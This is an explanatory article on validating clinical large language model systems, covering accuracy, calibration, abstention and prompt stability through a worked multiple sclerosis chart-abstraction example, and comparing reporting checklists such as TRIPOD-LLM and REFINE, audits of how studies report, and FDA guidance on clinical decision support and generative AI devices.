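# Clinical validation of large language models: accuracy, calibration, selective prediction and the case for testing prompt stability

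## What it means to validate a medical language-model system

Clinical validation of a large language model is the work of showing, with evidence, that a system built around the model performs adequately for a stated clinical use. Hospitals and companies now use such models to draft visit notes, pull facts out of patient records, summarise long charts and answer patients' messages. Each use needs its own evidence, because a model that copies a diagnosis correctly out of a note may still give a patient poor advice. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of a "validation set", meaning cases they hold back during development in order to tune a model. That is a different thing.)

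Researchers who validate these systems usually measure how often the answers are right, whether the system's confidence matches its accuracy, and whether it can decline the cases it would get wrong. In January 2026, four researchers at Century Health, a company that runs software for extracting data from patient records, proposed also checking whether answers stay the same when someone rewords the instructions (Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani et al., 2026, *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*). To judge that proposal, readers need to know how a language model arrives at an answer and why it may give different answers to what looks like the same question.

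### From prompt to answer

A large language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. In a clinical system, the prompt usually contains an instruction and the patient's note. It often also includes a "system prompt", which is fixed text from the developer that gives the model a role or some background. The clinician may never see the system prompt.

The model handles text as tokens, short chunks of characters that are often words or parts of words. In the simplest terms, developers train it to predict the next word from the words before it (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*). Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Technical foundations of large language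 models*, an introduction in German, uses the unfinished sentence "The heart beats in the ...", where a word like "chest" would get a high probability and most other words almost none.

The software can always pick the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, or it can pick one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. Suppose a model reads a clinic note and a yes-or-no question, and gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3. Under sampling, ten runs of the identical prompt will produce "no" about three times, even though the software is working as configured in every run.

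Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely token. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities in the example stay at 0.7 and 0.3. At 0.5 they sharpen to about 0.84 and 0.16, and at 2 they flatten to about 0.60 and 0.40. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of "yes" approaches 1, and by convention a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding.

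Changing the temperature does not change which answer is correct. If the correct answer for that note is "no", a model at temperature 0 is wrong every time, whereas sampling would have been right in three runs out of ten. When a model lists possible diagnoses, a low temperature may favour common ones and miss rare ones, while a high temperature increases the risk of implausible answers, according to *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*.

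Even at a temperature of 0, a system often gives different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traced this remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, but it returns 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. A server handles users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions inside the model. Users cannot see or control the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one the model picks, and every later token then depends on that choice.

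Some vendors no longer let developers change the temperature setting. Anthropic's *migration guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any temperature other than the default, and that a setting of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models either. An error message that a developer posted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, shows a GPT-5 model rejecting a temperature of 0.1 and accepting only 1. Many of these newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the software samples that reasoning token by token too, so two runs can diverge well before the final "yes" or "no". A study team that once relied on "temperature 0" in its protocol now has to run the same prompt several times and count how often the answer changes.

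That count measures repeatability. Prompt stability is a separate property. It means that the answer to a case stays the same when someone rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. The model computes new probabilities for the reworded prompt, and these could favour "no" where the old ones favoured "yes", even if the model always gives the same answer to an identical prompt.

### The model and the system around it

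A test evaluates one version of a model with one prompt and one set of settings, so nobody can validate a model by name alone. Many clinical systems also retrieve documents, such as treatment guidelines or earlier notes, and add them to the prompt. In those cases, the document collection and the search method are part of the system too. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) also includes the interface, the user, the patient, the institution and its data, because a careful clinician with time to spare will catch errors that a hurried one approves.

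All of these parts change, some without any action by the hospital. OpenAI sells access to dated versions of its models so that customers can keep using the same one, but it also retires them. For example, gpt-5-2025-08-07 shuts down on 11 December 2026, about sixteen months after the date in its name. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, and advises customers to compare the old model's outputs with its replacement's on representative requests before switching. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* describes a check on the temperature setting that had to leave out two Claude configurations because Anthropic had withdrawn those versions before the researchers ran it.

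Changing the model changes the system, even if the prompt stays the same word for word. Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 4.7 interprets prompts more literally than Opus 4.6 did and does not silently extend an instruction from one item to another. If a prompt allows common abbreviations for one disease subtype and doesn't mention the others, Opus 4.6 might apply the rule to all of them, while Opus 4.7 might apply it only to the subtype named.

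Prompts also change. Drawing on their experience running such a system, Kolbeinsson and colleagues describe one underlying model inside a vendor's default prompt, a hospital's own prompt template, and edits by local teams trying to improve its output. Clinical notes vary between institutions too. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026), which tested models on reports of stroke procedures within a single health system, cautions that performance may differ elsewhere because other institutions use different templates and terms.

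Validation results describe the version of the system that was tested. A changed version may well be better, but until someone reruns the test, nobody knows how far the old results apply to it. Patil and colleagues therefore want health systems to repeat validation after updates to the model and changes to the prompt or retrieval database.

### Reporting, testing and authorisation

People use the word "validated" loosely for three activities that different people carry out for different reasons.

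Reporting means telling readers what a study did. Researchers who follow a reporting checklist such as TRIPOD-LLM, the guideline by Gallifant and colleagues, name the model version, say how they designed the prompt and disclose settings such as temperature. The checklist sets no minimum level of performance, so a study could satisfy every item and still report that the model was wrong half the time.

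The evidence for validation comes from testing. Evaluators run the system on cases, compare its answers with a reference standard (the answers that count as correct, usually because clinicians set them), and decide whether the results are good enough for the intended use. A score alone can't settle that decision, because an error rate that is acceptable in a research database might be too high for a tool that recommends drug doses.

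Patil and colleagues separate two levels of testing. Offline tests on a fixed set of cases can show whether a model's outputs are plausible. Testing whether care improves once clinicians and patients act on those outputs requires comparing clinicians who use the system with usual care. Researchers usually measure accuracy, calibration, abstention and prompt stability offline.

Authorisation is a regulator's decision to allow a product into use across a whole market, or a hospital's decision to allow it on its own wards. The decision should rest on tests, but it does not replace them. Even after a regulator clears a product, a clinic may use it with notes, prompts and patients on which no one has tested it. A system without clearance has not necessarily failed a test, since some clinical software falls outside device regulation.

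### Which uses have one checkable answer

How hard a system is to test depends heavily on what it returns. The table lists four common uses alongside the risk tiers that Patil and colleagues propose.

| Use | What the system returns | One checkable answer? | Risk tier in Patil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart abstraction | A label from a fixed list | Usually | Lower |
| Diagnostic support | A diagnosis, or a ranked list of possible ones | Sometimes, and often only later | Higher |
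| Summaries | Free text | No | Lower for a visit summary; intermediate for a synthesis of the chart before a visit |
| Advice to patients | Free text or a conversation | Rarely | Lower for teaching material that a clinician reviews; higher when the system assesses symptoms itself |

Chart abstraction means turning the free text of a patient's record into a fixed label, such as a disease subtype. It is the easiest of the four to score, since the evidence is in the note and two people can read the same note and compare labels. Diagnosis is harder to score because a biopsy may show months later what the patient had, but not whether the model ranked the possibilities sensibly given the information available at the time.

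Summaries and advice often can't be checked by matching them to a correct answer. Two summaries of one hospital stay can differ in nearly every sentence and both be good. Gallifant and colleagues point out that most automatic scores for free text measure similarity to a reference text, and so may miss invented or missing facts. Human graders can look for these errors, but they disagree among themselves, and in medicine there is often no single correct answer.

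In chart abstraction, the correct answer is what the note records, even if the note is wrong about the patient. If a neurologist wrote down the wrong subtype, a correct abstraction repeats the mistake. Kolbeinsson and colleagues define their task this way, as strictly abstracting what the note documents. They also kept borderline notes that only hint at the course of the disease, because a model that reads too much into such notes could do harm. These notes have one checkable answer only once clinicians have agreed on a rule.

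### Two hundred clinic notes

To compare the measures, suppose a hospital wants a register of its patients with relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis. In multiple sclerosis, the immune system damages the insulation around nerve fibres. Patients with the relapsing-remitting form have attacks followed by full or partial recovery, while in progressive forms disability builds up steadily. The subtype often appears only in the free text of clinic notes, and reading thousands of notes by hand is slow.

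The hospital tries a language model on 200 notes from 200 patients. The prompt for each note is: "Does this note document relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis? Answer yes or no." The system returns an answer and a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 meant to be the probability that the answer is right. Two neurologists have read every note separately, and a third has settled their disagreements. In the resulting reference standard, the correct answer is "yes" for 120 notes and "no" for 80. The 80 include notes that record another subtype and notes that mention multiple sclerosis without specifying the subtype. Kolbeinsson and colleagues used six labels for a similar task, but this example uses two to keep the arithmetic simple. The model version, prompt and settings stay fixed unless stated otherwise.

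The hospital can put four questions to these notes:

- How often is the model right? This is accuracy, and it matters which way the errors run. A false "yes" puts the wrong patient on the register, while a false "no" leaves one off.
- Does its confidence match? If the system attaches a confidence of 0.9 to 50 of its answers, about 45 of those should be correct. The name for this agreement is calibration.
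- Can it hold back when unsure? The hospital might accept the confident answers and send the remaining notes to a neurologist, an arrangement that researchers call selective prediction.
- Does its answer survive rewording? A colleague might change the prompt to "Answer yes or no: this note records relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis." The request is the same, so the answers should be too.

A reworded prompt has to ask the same question as the original. "Does this patient have relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis?" fails this test because it asks about the patient, while the original asked about the note. If the note describes attacks and recoveries but doesn't state a subtype, a model could reasonably answer "no" to the original and "yes" to the variant. The changed answer would then be due to a badly written variant rather than an unstable model.

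A good result on one question guarantees little about the others. A system that answered "yes" to every note, whatever the wording, would pass the rewording test perfectly. But it would classify 120 of 200 notes correctly and wrongly add the other 80 patients to the register.

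## What reporting checklists ask of authors

If the hospital submits a paper on its trial on the 200 notes to a medical journal, the editor may ask for a completed reporting checklist. Authors usually enter the page where they reported each item. An incomplete checklist can keep the paper from being published, but checklists have no legal force, unlike a regulator's rules. They can still influence what researchers measure, since a team that reads one while planning a study is more likely to run the tests it names.

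TRIPOD, a widely used family of checklists that dates from 2015, originally covered statistical models that predict a diagnosis or a patient's outcome. TRIPOD+AI later extended it to machine learning. These checklists offer little guidance on the wording of a prompt, or on software that picks its answers partly at random. Since 2024, several groups have published checklists for language models. Many used a version of the Delphi process, in which a panel of experts votes on a draft over several rounds.

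The hospital used its notes to test the model's accuracy, calibration, abstention and stability when prompts are reworded. It could complete every applicable item on most of these checklists while reporting only accuracy.

### TRIPOD-LLM

TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant and colleagues published in January 2025, has 19 main items divided into 50 subitems. Authors first classify their study by research design and task, which determines the subitems they must answer. Thirty-two of the 50 apply to every study. The hospital's study evaluates an existing model, and its task is "classification", which means assigning predefined labels to text. Gallifant and colleagues give an example of this task that is close to the hospital's: deciding whether a sentence in a clinic note mentions social circumstances that affect health.

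The hospital would name the model and version (item 6a) and, because the model belongs to a vendor, the date it ran the notes through the model (7c). It would describe how it designed and chose the prompt (9a) and what data it used to do so (9b). Item 6c, which covers how the model generated its text, lists the temperature, the seed (a number that starts the software's random draws) and "any prompt engineering (including consistency of outputs)".

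That parenthesis is the closest TRIPOD-LLM comes to prompt stability. "Consistency" could mean repeatability, prompt stability, or only that the outputs keep the same format from note to note. A team that ran ten notes twice and a team that tried five paraphrases of the prompt on all 200 notes could both complete that checklist item.

Gallifant and colleagues argue that fully describing how prompts were developed ensures prompts that draw "stable and reproducible performance" from a model. This seems too optimistic, because the model's answers may still change when someone rephrases a prompt, even if the team documented every step of developing it.

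The TRIPOD-LLM checklist applies item 6c to studies that develop a model, study methods or evaluate an existing model, but not to "LLM evaluation in healthcare settings", the category for systems that clinicians use in their work. The categories overlap, so authors can select more than one, but the TRIPOD-LLM website filters the items by the design selected. A team that chose only the healthcare category could therefore miss the line about prompts and temperature.

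Two items apply to confidence scores. Under 6d, authors specify what the model returned, such as a probability or a label. Under 6e, which applies to classification, they explain how they determined any probabilities and set any thresholds. None of the 50 subitems mentions calibration or abstention by name. If the hospital accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 and sent the other notes to a neurologist, it would have to explain where the scores came from and why it chose 0.8. It would not have to report how well calibrated the scores were, how many notes fell below the threshold, or how accurate the accepted answers were.

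Item 7a does list accuracy, along with consistency, relevance and types of error. But it applies to tasks such as summarisation, translation and long-form question answering, not to classification. Under item 17, which applies to every study, authors report performance on metrics they specified in advance, but the item refers back to 7a for those metrics. The hospital therefore has only 7c to follow, under which it defines its evaluation metrics without guidance on which to choose.

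Almost any author of such a study would report accuracy anyway. The omission matters more for consistency, because yes-or-no answers are the easiest to compare across runs and wordings. The checklist mentions consistency for this task only in the parenthesis in 6c.

TRIPOD-LLM is more thorough about the reference standard. The hospital would report how many people labelled the notes, what share of notes more than one person labelled, how often the labellers agreed, and what training and instructions they had (items 7d and 8a to 8c). A reader needs this to interpret an accuracy figure. If the two neurologists disagreed on 30 of the 200 notes and the third settled those labels, a model that differs from the final labels on 15 notes may be about as accurate as the notes allow.

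Gallifant and colleagues could fairly answer a complaint about missing tests by pointing to their statement that TRIPOD-LLM does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate models and is not a tool for appraising quality. On this view, a list of disclosures should not require the hospital to measure calibration. But disclosure and prescription are hard to separate here, because item 7a already names particular qualities to measure. Authors who see "accuracy" on the form but not "calibration" may reasonably conclude that only accuracy is expected.

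The checklist may also change, because Gallifant and colleagues set it up as a "living" document. An expert panel meets every three months to consider public comments and new literature, and it can reword, merge, split or retire items. The panel can also call an extra review if the field changes suddenly. A fillable copy of *The TRIPOD-LLM Statement* that accompanied a 2026 paper still has the 2025 wording for items 1 and 3a, but this is weak evidence about the other items, since authors can attach an old form. Authors should take the wording from the website and cite the version they used, as Gallifant and colleagues request.

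### REFINE

A second general checklist, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026. It has 44 items in six sections, one of which is devoted to randomness in the output. A panel of 54 experts voted on the items in two rounds and kept those that at least 75% of them supported. REFINE also comes with instructions for every item, which make it more specific than TRIPOD-LLM about several of the tests in question.

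The table shows seven REFINE items and what the hospital could enter if it had run one prompt once on each note.

| REFINE item | What authors report | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | The full prompt, word for word | The yes-or-no question |
| 3.1 | Temperature, seed and other settings | The settings it used |
| 3.2 | Who ran the prompts, and how many attempts they made | A data analyst; one attempt per note |
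| 3.3 | How they chose the final answer, including any rejection filters | The only answer; no filter |
| 5.1 | The evaluation method and performance metrics | Accuracy, and errors in each direction |
| 5.6 | How answers varied when they repeated identical prompts | Nothing to report |
| 5.7 | How prompting strategies and revisions affected performance | Nothing to report |

For each item, authors mark "Yes", "Partial", "No" or "N/A". The hospital could mark "Yes" for five of these seven. If it then ran every note ten times and found that many answers changed, it could also mark "Yes" for 5.6, and disclosing this bad result would make its form look more complete. A reporting checklist should work this way, because readers can only take account of problems they know about.

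REFINE lists calibration as an example in item 5.1, alongside sensitivity and specificity (which measure missed cases and false alarms separately), so authors can comply by reporting only those two. REFINE doesn't mention abstention. The closest item is 3.3, which requires authors to report "any rejection filters". A rule that sends low-confidence answers to a neurologist would presumably count as one. As with TRIPOD-LLM, the hospital would have to disclose the rule but not how well it worked.

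Item 5.6 is a clear improvement on the term "consistency" in TRIPOD-LLM because it can hardly be read as anything but a test of repeatability. Under this item, authors report the results of running identical prompts repeatedly at the same settings, give examples of answers that differed, and state what prevents others from reproducing the outputs exactly.

Item 5.7 covers prompting strategies rather than prompt stability. The strategies it lists include giving the model instructions alone, adding worked examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and prompting in another language. Most of these change the substance of the prompt, so a change in the model's answers would be unsurprising and might be welcome. The item also covers revisions, such as a comparison of an initial prompt with a later one. Teams usually revise a prompt to improve it, whereas a test of prompt stability uses new wording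 that should make no difference.

Authors also report a different outcome under 5.7, the effect on performance or output quality, which can stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose two wordings of the hospital's question each produce 20 errors in the 200 notes, so both are 90% accurate. The wordings agree on every note if the errors fall on the same 20 notes, but disagree on 40, a fifth of the register's candidates, if none of the errors overlap. A paper that reported "90% with either prompt" would satisfy 5.7 in both cases. A team that tested paraphrases could report the results under this item, but nothing in the instruction would lead it to run the test.

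Mese and colleagues acknowledge that REFINE has limits. Imaging specialists dominate the panel, although the items on prompts and randomness apply just as well to text-only systems. The group did not test the checklist with outside users before releasing it, and plans to review the items every two years.

### Checklists with narrower aims

An earlier checklist goes further on prompts than either of these. Miao, Chen and colleagues (2024), who introduced the MI-CLAIM-GEN checklist in *The Minimum Information about CLinical Artificial Intelligence Checklist for Generative Modeling Research*, ask authors to share every prompt they tested, word for word, with its performance and a discussion of how robust the model is to different prompts. If users will write their own prompts in deployment, authors should also evaluate those prompts and the variation they cause. Miao and colleagues also "strongly"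 encourage prompt sensitivity tests to understand how a model fails.

Very little of this appears on the form that authors fill in. It has a line for sharing "all prompts tested", as part of the highest of several tiers of openness, and a general line about showing that the model is not brittle. Only the accompanying article mentions prompt sensitivity, so an author who worked from the form alone would probably never learn that the test is recommended. Neither the form nor the article mentions calibration or abstention.

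MI-CLAIM-GEN also asks authors to tune the prompt on a separate set of cases, because a team that tries many prompts on its test cases and keeps the best one has in effect fitted the prompt to those cases. Miao and colleagues note that earlier studies used 5% of their data, or at least 50 to 100 samples, for tuning. The hospital could tune its prompt on 50 of its 200 notes and test it on the other 150. If it tuned on all 200, its reported accuracy would probably be too high. Item 4.10 of REFINE similarly asks authors to confirm that they used no test data to optimise the prompt.

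MI-CLEAR-LLM, published in September 2024 and updated in 2025, is a short checklist for studies of accuracy. Its main contribution concerns repeated runs. Authors should report how many times they queried the model, how they combined the answers, and whether they analysed the agreement between attempts (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026, *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*). The checklist also covers the exact text of prompts and how researchers accessed the model, such as through a chat window or a programming interface (Mese and colleagues). The access method matters because researchers often cannot control temperature in a chat window.

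Two other checklists are for particular kinds of study. Mese and colleagues describe DEAL as having one pathway for teams that develop models and another for teams that use them off the shelf. CHART is for studies of chatbots that give health advice, and emphasizes how researchers wrote and posed their queries.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026), the most specialised of the new checklists, covers summaries. Eleven experts agreed unanimously on its 24 items after three rounds of discussion in person. They debated prompts and decided that studies should disclose them in full, in the paper, an appendix or an open repository. Under an optional item, studies that use one language model to grade another's summaries should also report whether the grader's scores are stable over several runs. This is sensible because an unstable grader could make a stable system appear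 inconsistent.

### Proposals that name calibration, abstention or rewording

Researchers had already put calibration and rewording on a common list of things to evaluate before most of these checklists appeared in their final form. Bedi, Liu and colleagues published a systematic review in JAMA in 2025, *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, in which they sorted evaluations into seven dimensions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, adopted the scheme for their own review, and describe the dimensions as follows:

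- accuracy, or agreement with a reference answer
- comprehensiveness, or coverage of everything clinically relevant
- factuality, including whether cited sources are correct
- robustness, or stability when the input contains typos or paraphrases, or when someone repeats an identical query
- fairness, bias and toxicity
- deployment metrics, such as speed and cost
- calibration and uncertainty

Stability under paraphrase was therefore a recognised part of evaluation about a year before Kolbeinsson and colleagues at Century Health proposed adding it to clinical validation. However, the scheme's robustness dimension covers both paraphrases and repeated identical queries. A study that only ran the same prompt twice counts as having measured robustness, and a reader who sees the dimension ticked can't tell which test the researchers ran. The scheme has no separate dimension for abstention.

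The scheme also classifies studies without requiring anything of authors. Two publications from 2026 come closer to setting requirements. In August, Patil and colleagues listed what clinical reports should specify "at minimum", including the model version, date of access, prompt strategy, generation settings where available, failure modes and results for subgroups of patients. Calibration is not on that list, but later in the same paragraph they write that studies should report more than accuracy, and they name calibration and the handling of uncertainty among the relevant outcomes. They also suggest that researchers keep transcripts of inputs and outputs so others can still examine the results after a vendor withdraws the model. An outsider could use these transcripts to work out a system's calibration even if the original study did not report it, provided they included confidence scores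 and the correct answers.

In October, Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026) proposed a minimum standard in *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*. It applies to studies that make claims about the clinical performance or deployment of models that read medical images together with text. Authors would report confidence intervals, an analysis of how serious the errors were, and "calibration or selective-prediction measures where applicable". Neither TRIPOD-LLM nor REFINE names both calibration and selective prediction in a minimum standard.

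The wording is weak, though, because the "or" lets a study report calibration without abstention, and "where applicable" leaves the decision to authors, who may prefer not to run the analysis. The proposal also comes from a single review article by seven authors, with no panel or vote. It includes "stress tests appropriate to the intended use", which could cover paraphrases, but it does not mention them.

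The next table compares these documents on the properties at issue.

| Document | Accuracy | Calibration | Abstention | Repeated runs | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM (Gallifant and colleagues) | Yes, for free-text tasks | No; authors explain how they determined probabilities | No; authors explain thresholds | Possibly, as "consistency of outputs" | Possibly, under the same phrase |
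| MI-CLAIM-GEN (Miao and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | No; authors report random seeds | Article encourages sensitivity tests; form omits them |
| REFINE (Mese and colleagues) | Yes, through metrics such as sensitivity | As one example of a metric | No; authors disclose rejection filters | Yes | No; authors compare strategies and revisions |
| Seven dimensions of Bedi and colleagues, as Zhang and colleagues describe them | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, within robustness | Yes, within robustness |
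| Proposed minimum standard (Mehmood and colleagues) | Yes, as clinically meaningful metrics | Where applicable, as an alternative to selective prediction | Where applicable, as an alternative to calibration | No | No |

No row has a plain "yes" for all five. A hospital that wanted to publish evidence on all of them would have to combine several documents or decide for itself to run the tests.

### What authors report in practice

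Authors have so far followed reporting checklists poorly. The most detailed count comes from radiology, where Suh and colleagues checked 246 studies of language models, published between 30 November 2022 and 31 December 2024, for elements drawn from MI-CLEAR-LLM and TRIPOD-LLM. The audit's last author helped write MI-CLEAR-LLM, so the team had an interest in the subject. But deciding whether a paper includes its prompt takes little judgement, and in a trial on 29 articles the reviewers agreed 97% of the time.

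Every study named its model, but only 27.6% gave the exact version and 35.8% gave the date of use. Full prompts appeared in 41.1% of the studies, partial prompts in 32.9%, and no prompts in 26.0%. The number of attempts appeared in 22.8%. The share of studies reporting temperature and related settings is 16.7% in the paper's abstract and main table but 13.8% in its text. The higher figure fits the table's counts of 17 studies from the earlier part of the period and 24 from the later part.

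These percentages measure disclosure, and some teams may have run tests that they did not write up. Even so, only 28 of the 246 studies, or about one in nine, published any evidence on repeatability. Of the 56 studies that stated a number of attempts, 51 had queried the model more than once, and 28 of those analysed how well the answers agreed.

Suh and colleagues also compared studies from before and after 25 July 2024, the day TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online. The share of studies reporting full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. This was the only change in the reporting of model use that remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

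The later group covers only five months, and many of its papers must have been with journals before the checklist existed, as Suh and colleagues acknowledge. The fall therefore doesn't show that the checklist made reporting worse, or that authors ignored it. Part of the fall is also a move from full to partial disclosure, since the share of studies that gave at least some of their prompt fell much less, from 77% to 70%. Within each period, the audit found no significant trend over time in the reporting of full prompts. The comparison is best read as a baseline from a time when hardly any authors could have used the new checklists.

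The same caution applies to a smaller audit, *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025). Unger, Soffer and colleagues checked 23 studies from 2023 and 2024 against TRIPOD-LLM and found frequent omissions in data handling, prompting strategies and transparency. They ran their literature search on 21 July 2024, four days before the checklist came out, so none of the 23 teams could have been following it.

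Khoruzhaya and colleagues reviewed 216 publications on medical summarisation from a slightly later period, 2023 to 2025, and found that 211 cited no reporting standard of any kind. The omission is harder to excuse in these later papers, and older standards for medical AI were available throughout the period. The reviewers also judged 192 of the studies to be at high risk of bias, mainly because the authors had not properly documented their prompts, model versions or evaluation methods. Poor documentation can make it hard to tell a careless study from a careful one.

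The best figures here on calibration come from eye medicine. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 187 studies from 2023 and 2024 and sorted them by the dimensions Bedi and colleagues used, adding one for readability. Of these studies, 176 (94.1%) covered accuracy and five (2.7%) covered calibration or uncertainty. Calibration is a much older idea than language models, so novelty is unlikely to explain why so few studies covered it.

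Even the accuracy results were hard to use. Zhang and colleagues pooled 28 evaluations of diagnosis from 17 of the studies and found an accuracy of 59.4%, but chance could explain only a small part of the variation between evaluations. GPT-3.5 had a higher pooled accuracy than GPT-4, its more capable successor, which probably reflects differences in the cases and methods more than in the models. About a quarter of the 187 papers did not give enough detail for the reviewers to tell whether the data came from real patients.

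Anyone who has the full prompt and access to the model can test prompt stability by writing five paraphrases and checking whether the answers change, even if the original authors never thought of doing so. With only part of the prompt, they can't be sure they are rewording the right thing. In 145 of the 246 radiology studies, the authors did not publish the full prompt, so readers who wanted to run this test would have had to ask them for it.

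## What regulators and health systems require

A hospital has to consider medical device law even if it never submits a paper and can therefore ignore reporting checklists. Which rules apply depends mostly on the purpose for which the software is made or sold. The same model may therefore fall under different rules when it copies disease subtypes into a research register than when it suggests diagnoses to a neurologist.

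### When software counts as a medical device in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some tools that support clinicians' decisions, provided they meet four criteria. The agency's current reading of these is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). In short, the tool must:

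1. not process medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors
2. display or analyse medical information, such as notes, test results or guidelines
3. support or advise a health professional, without replacing or directing their judgement
4. let that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The four criteria are law, but they determine only whether the FDA regulates a tool. None of them mentions calibration, abstention or the wording of prompts. The guidance that interprets them is final but not binding, and the FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means recommended, not required.

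The criteria probably don't need to be applied to the hospital's register of multiple sclerosis patients, because its model copies a documented subtype into a research database and nobody intends the output to guide a patient's care. If the hospital had bought a version that suggests diagnoses, the result under the criteria would depend on the details, as the table shows.

| Version of the tool | Likely position under the FDA's guidance |
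|---|---|
| Copies the subtype into a research register | Not a device, because it has no diagnostic or treatment purpose |
| Gives a neurologist a ranked list of diagnoses, based on notes and test results | Not a device, if the neurologist can review the basis for the list |
| Gives the neurologist a single diagnosis | A device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria |
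| Also analyses the patient's brain scans | A device |
| Advises on a decision too urgent for the neurologist to check the reasoning | A device |
| Gives its suggestions to patients | A device |

The third row is open to interpretation. The FDA's example is a tool that normally lists several diagnoses but may give only one when the alternatives are highly improbable. The law firm Covington (2026) points out that the guidance does not define "clinically appropriate". A language model can give a single confident diagnosis even when the alternatives are plausible, so a developer would need evidence about the model's confidence to rely on this exception safely.

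The fourth criterion is also hard for language models to meet. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by describing the data used to develop the tool and the results of its validation, including any patient groups for which performance is untested or highly variable, but a company that builds on a commercial model usually hasn't seen the training data. The FDA accepts other approaches if clinicians can still review the basis for a recommendation. Showing the neurologist the relevant sentences from the note would help, but it wouldn't show how often the model gets such notes wrong.

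The register's regulatory status can also change. If the hospital starts using it to pick patients for a change of treatment, the tool then has a medical purpose. It might still fall outside regulation, because the FDA counts producing patient summaries and matching records to clinical guidelines as support for a professional's decision. But the hospital would have to check all four criteria and validate the tool for the new use.

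### What the FDA wants to see in tests

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out the agency's expectations for tools that are devices. It is draft guidance, and it would not be binding even in final form. Its web page still carried the label "Not for implementation" in July 2026. The guidance covers AI-enabled devices in general and was not written with language models particularly in mind.

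Even so, the draft is far more specific about testing than the reporting checklists are. Developers would set their success criteria before the study and normally judge the result by a 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data. If the hospital's tool were a device with a target of 88% accuracy, getting 180 of 200 notes right (90%) would not show that it met the target, because the interval runs from about 85% to 93%. The notes also all come from one hospital, and the FDA generally considers data from a single site inadequate for judging whether the cases represent the intended patients. It suggests that three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

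Under the FDA's draft guidance, developers would explain any calibration of the model's output. The FDA lists calibration plots among the ways to evaluate a continuous risk score, but for a yes-or-no output it lists measures such as sensitivity and specificity. A developer whose tool returned only "yes" or "no" could reasonably conclude that the draft does not call for a calibration test, even if the software computed a confidence score internally.

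The draft addresses abstention through quality filters, which reject some inputs before the model gives a result. The FDA is concerned that a filter may remove hard cases along with bad data and make the model look better than it is. It recommends checking how many cases the filter drops and recalculating performance with every dropped case counted as wrong. If a filter dropped 40 of the 200 notes and the model was right on 152 of the remaining 160, its accuracy would be 95%. In the worst case, it would be 152 out of 200, or 76%. The same calculation works for a model that declines to answer after reading the note, although the draft does not discuss that case.

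The FDA draft does not mention prompts in its validation section or its appendix on performance testing, but two of its recommendations could cover them. The first is that developers test robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use" where the risk justifies it. The second is that they study repeatability and reproducibility when feasible. The FDA defines reproducibility as agreement between measurements taken under different conditions that the developer specified in advance, such as different operators, so five wordings of a prompt could count as five conditions. But the FDA's examples are about sensors, cameras and their operators, so a developer who tested only those would have followed the draft as written.

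### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

In August 2026 the FDA began asking, in a paper, how it should handle generative AI. Digital Health Insights reports that the FDA acknowledged that test methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI devices. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy, according to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page. It drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

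The FDA's discussion paper nevertheless comes closest to naming all the tests at issue. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the paper's ten elements, from which tests could be chosen according to a device's use and risk. One covers calibration, uncertainty and deferring to a clinician, and treats false confidence on contested or outdated information as a safety failure. Another covers repeated runs, paraphrases, the order of inputs and long conversations. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions, supports much of what the agency is considering. That support is a reason to discount its predictions about future policy, though it hardly affects the reliability of its list of the elements.

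Developers would test the product as patients or clinicians will use it, not just the underlying model. The amount of testing would depend on how independently the product acts and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. For example, Innolitics rates advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash as low risk, and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain as high risk.

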